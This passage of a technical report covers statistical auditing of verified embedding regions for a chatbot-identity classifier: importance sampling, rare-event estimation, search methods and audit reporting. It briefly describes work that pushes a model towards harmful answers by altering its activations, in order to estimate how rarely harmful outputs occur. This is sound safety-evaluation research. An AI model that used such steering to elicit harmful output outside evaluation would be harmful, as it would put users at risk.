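To estimate false exclusion, the auditor needs texts with the right meaning, which people can write on request. False inclusion requires texts that land in S, and nobody can tell where a sentence will land by reading it. Random text seldom lands in a small region, and *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that plain sampling takes about 1/p draws to see one event of probability p. If one message in ten million lands in a particular box, the auditor has to embed about three billion messages to collect 300 from it. In the invented audit, an average of two of the 2,000,000 messages land in each region, which is enough to estimate a rate for all 750 regions together but not for any one of them.

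The difference shrinks if the auditor wants the false exclusion rate for real messages instead of paraphrases. If one message in 1,000 asks about identity, someone has to read about 300,000 random messages to find 300 that do. Reading only the messages that N flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the identity questions that N misses, all of which lie outside every verified region.

Giving some texts a higher chance of selection than others lets an auditor read fewer texts without biasing the result, provided the auditor knows each text's chance. Dobi and colleagues give content a higher chance if many people saw it or a risk model scores it highly, and then divide each item's contribution by that chance. A small constant in the formula keeps the chance above zero for every item, including those scored as harmless by the risk model. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a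 Haystack*, also adjust the chances as labels come in, for tasks where one item in a million belongs to the wanted class.

Suppose the method is applied to the 1,500 messages inside the regions. A second encoder marks 150 of them as suspicious because it places them far from every seed. The reviewers read 50 of these and 50 of the other 1,350, and find ten wrong messages in the suspicious group and one in the other. That is 11 per cent of the messages read, but each suspicious message read represents three in its group, and each of the others represents 27. The estimated number of wrong messages is therefore 10 × 3 + 1 × 27 = 57, or 3.8 per cent of the 1,500.

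Almost half of that estimate comes from one message, so that message is worth rereading. Dobi and colleagues flag such cases automatically. They also report an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 61, although the reviewers read 100 messages.

### Sampling from a language model

An operator without a log of messages can declare D to be the texts that a fixed language model writes when told to imitate a chatbot's users. The model gives every text s an exact probability p(s), which allows importance sampling. The auditor draws texts from a proposal distribution q that lands in the regions more often, for example the same model told to write sentences close to a seed, and weights each text by p(s)/q(s). A sentence that D produces once in a billion draws and q once in a thousand has a weight of one millionth.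 The false inclusion rate is then approximately

(total weight of the wrong texts in S) / (total weight of all texts in S).

Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. Their proposal distribution came from a copy of the model, which they pushed towards harmful answers by altering its internal activations. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

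The method requires that q can produce every text that D can. A proposal model told to write only about robots may never produce "Are you a doctor?", and the estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is missing. Angell and colleagues guard against this by mixing the original model into the proposal at each word. Even with that safeguard, a text that q rarely writes but D often does will receive a huge weight when it appears, and a single such text can dominate the estimate.

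Working with vectors instead of texts removes the need for text probabilities but brings back the embedding gap. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often text from a named distribution makes a small language model output a particular token. The probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The model outputs the token exactly when its last activation vector lies in a certain set, so the task resembles estimating how often text lands in a region. Methods that search over texts often found no text that triggered the token, so they estimated its probability as zero.

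Parulekar and Liu instead fit a curve to the activations and approach the set in stages. They draw points from the curve, keep those closest to producing the token, replace the rest with copies of the kept points, move the copies a little, and repeat. Multiplying together the fraction of points kept at each stage gives an estimate of the probability that a point drawn from the curve lies in the set. If half of the points are kept at each of 20 stages, the estimate is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. For a box S, the stages could be smaller and smaller boxes, ending at S.

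The result is only as accurate as the fitted curve, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. For a verified region, it would estimate how often text lands in S, which is the denominator of the false inclusion rate. The numerator also depends on what that text means, and a point can't be assigned a meaning until someone finds a sentence for it.

### Corpus search, targeted rewriting and decoded samples

Three kinds of search find wrong sentences faster than random sampling does. An auditor can look through a large corpus for texts whose embeddings lie in or near the region. People or a language model can rewrite a seed so that the wording stays close and the meaning changes, as in "Are you a doctor?". Or the auditor can decode points sampled from the region. A wrong sentence inside S proves an error whichever way the auditor found it, but the methods differ in what they need before a count of such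 sentences becomes a rate:

| Method | What a rate requires | Population it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | Every corpus text in S, or a random sample of those texts | The corpus |
| Targeted rewriting | A fixed program whose probability for each text the auditor knows or can sample from | The program's output |
| Decoded samples | The probability that the decoder produces each text, and its probability under D | D, after reweighting |

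Corpus search comes closest to measuring a real rate, because testing membership takes little enough compute to do for every text. Searching only the nearest hundred texts loses this advantage. It favours texts near the centre of a region, and wrong sentences may be more common towards the edges.

Targeted rewriting is the best way to find errors quickly because a person can aim at the distinctions that matter, but this also means that its success rate measures the tester's skill. If a tester tries 2,000 edits and four land inside the verified regions, we can't conclude that 0.2 per cent of any wider population of texts is wrong. Casadio and colleagues' share of wrong variants inside the regions is a true rate, but only for the variants produced by their rules and by Vicuna.

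The share of decoded samples that are wrong does not give the false inclusion rate, because the auditor samples points rather than sentences, and a decoder may turn many points into the same sentence. Suppose 60 sampled points decode to texts that embed inside the box, and 30 of them read "Are you a robot?" and 30 "Are you a doctor?". The second question does not belong in the box, so half of the decoded texts are wrong. But if users ask the first question 99 times as often as the second, the false inclusion rate for these two sentences is 1 per cent. To correct the decoded share, the auditor would have to know how much of the box decodes to each sentence, which is not feasible for most decoders. The exclusivity and completeness scores of Appapogu and colleagues have the same limitation.

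### What a report on a verified region should state

Casadio and colleagues ask authors to report how they drew their regions, from which kinds of variant, and with what volume, generalisability and embedding error, alongside verifiability. Those figures describe the regions. An operator who has to decide whether to rely on them also needs the populations, the raw counts and the judge's error rates, as in this report on the invented audit:

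| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Regions | 3,400 drawn, 750 verified, with the versions of the encoder, the reduction and the classifier |
| Labelling rule | Ambiguous questions count as identity questions |
| Population for false inclusion | 2,000,000 messages from one month, 1,500 of them inside the regions |
| False inclusion | 15 of 300 marked wrong, 1.2% after correction, interval 0–6.3% |
| Judge | Passed 96 of 100 right sentences, caught 90 of 100 wrong ones |
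| Population for false exclusion | Five people's rewordings of 60 seed sentences |
| False exclusion | 210 of 300 outside, 70%, interval 60–79% after grouping by seed |
| Targeted search | 2,000 edits tried, four wrong sentences inside, printed in full, no rate |
| Embedding error | Regions with a wrong sentence, with the number of test sentences and of their sources |

The raw counts let a reader with a different population redo the arithmetic. For example, a company whose users ask about identity ten times as often can put its own π into the formula, if its other messages resemble those in the audit. The report also needs a date, because the rates describe one month's messages and the operator has to estimate them again when users start to write differently. The proof, by contrast, holds until someone changes the classifier or the region.
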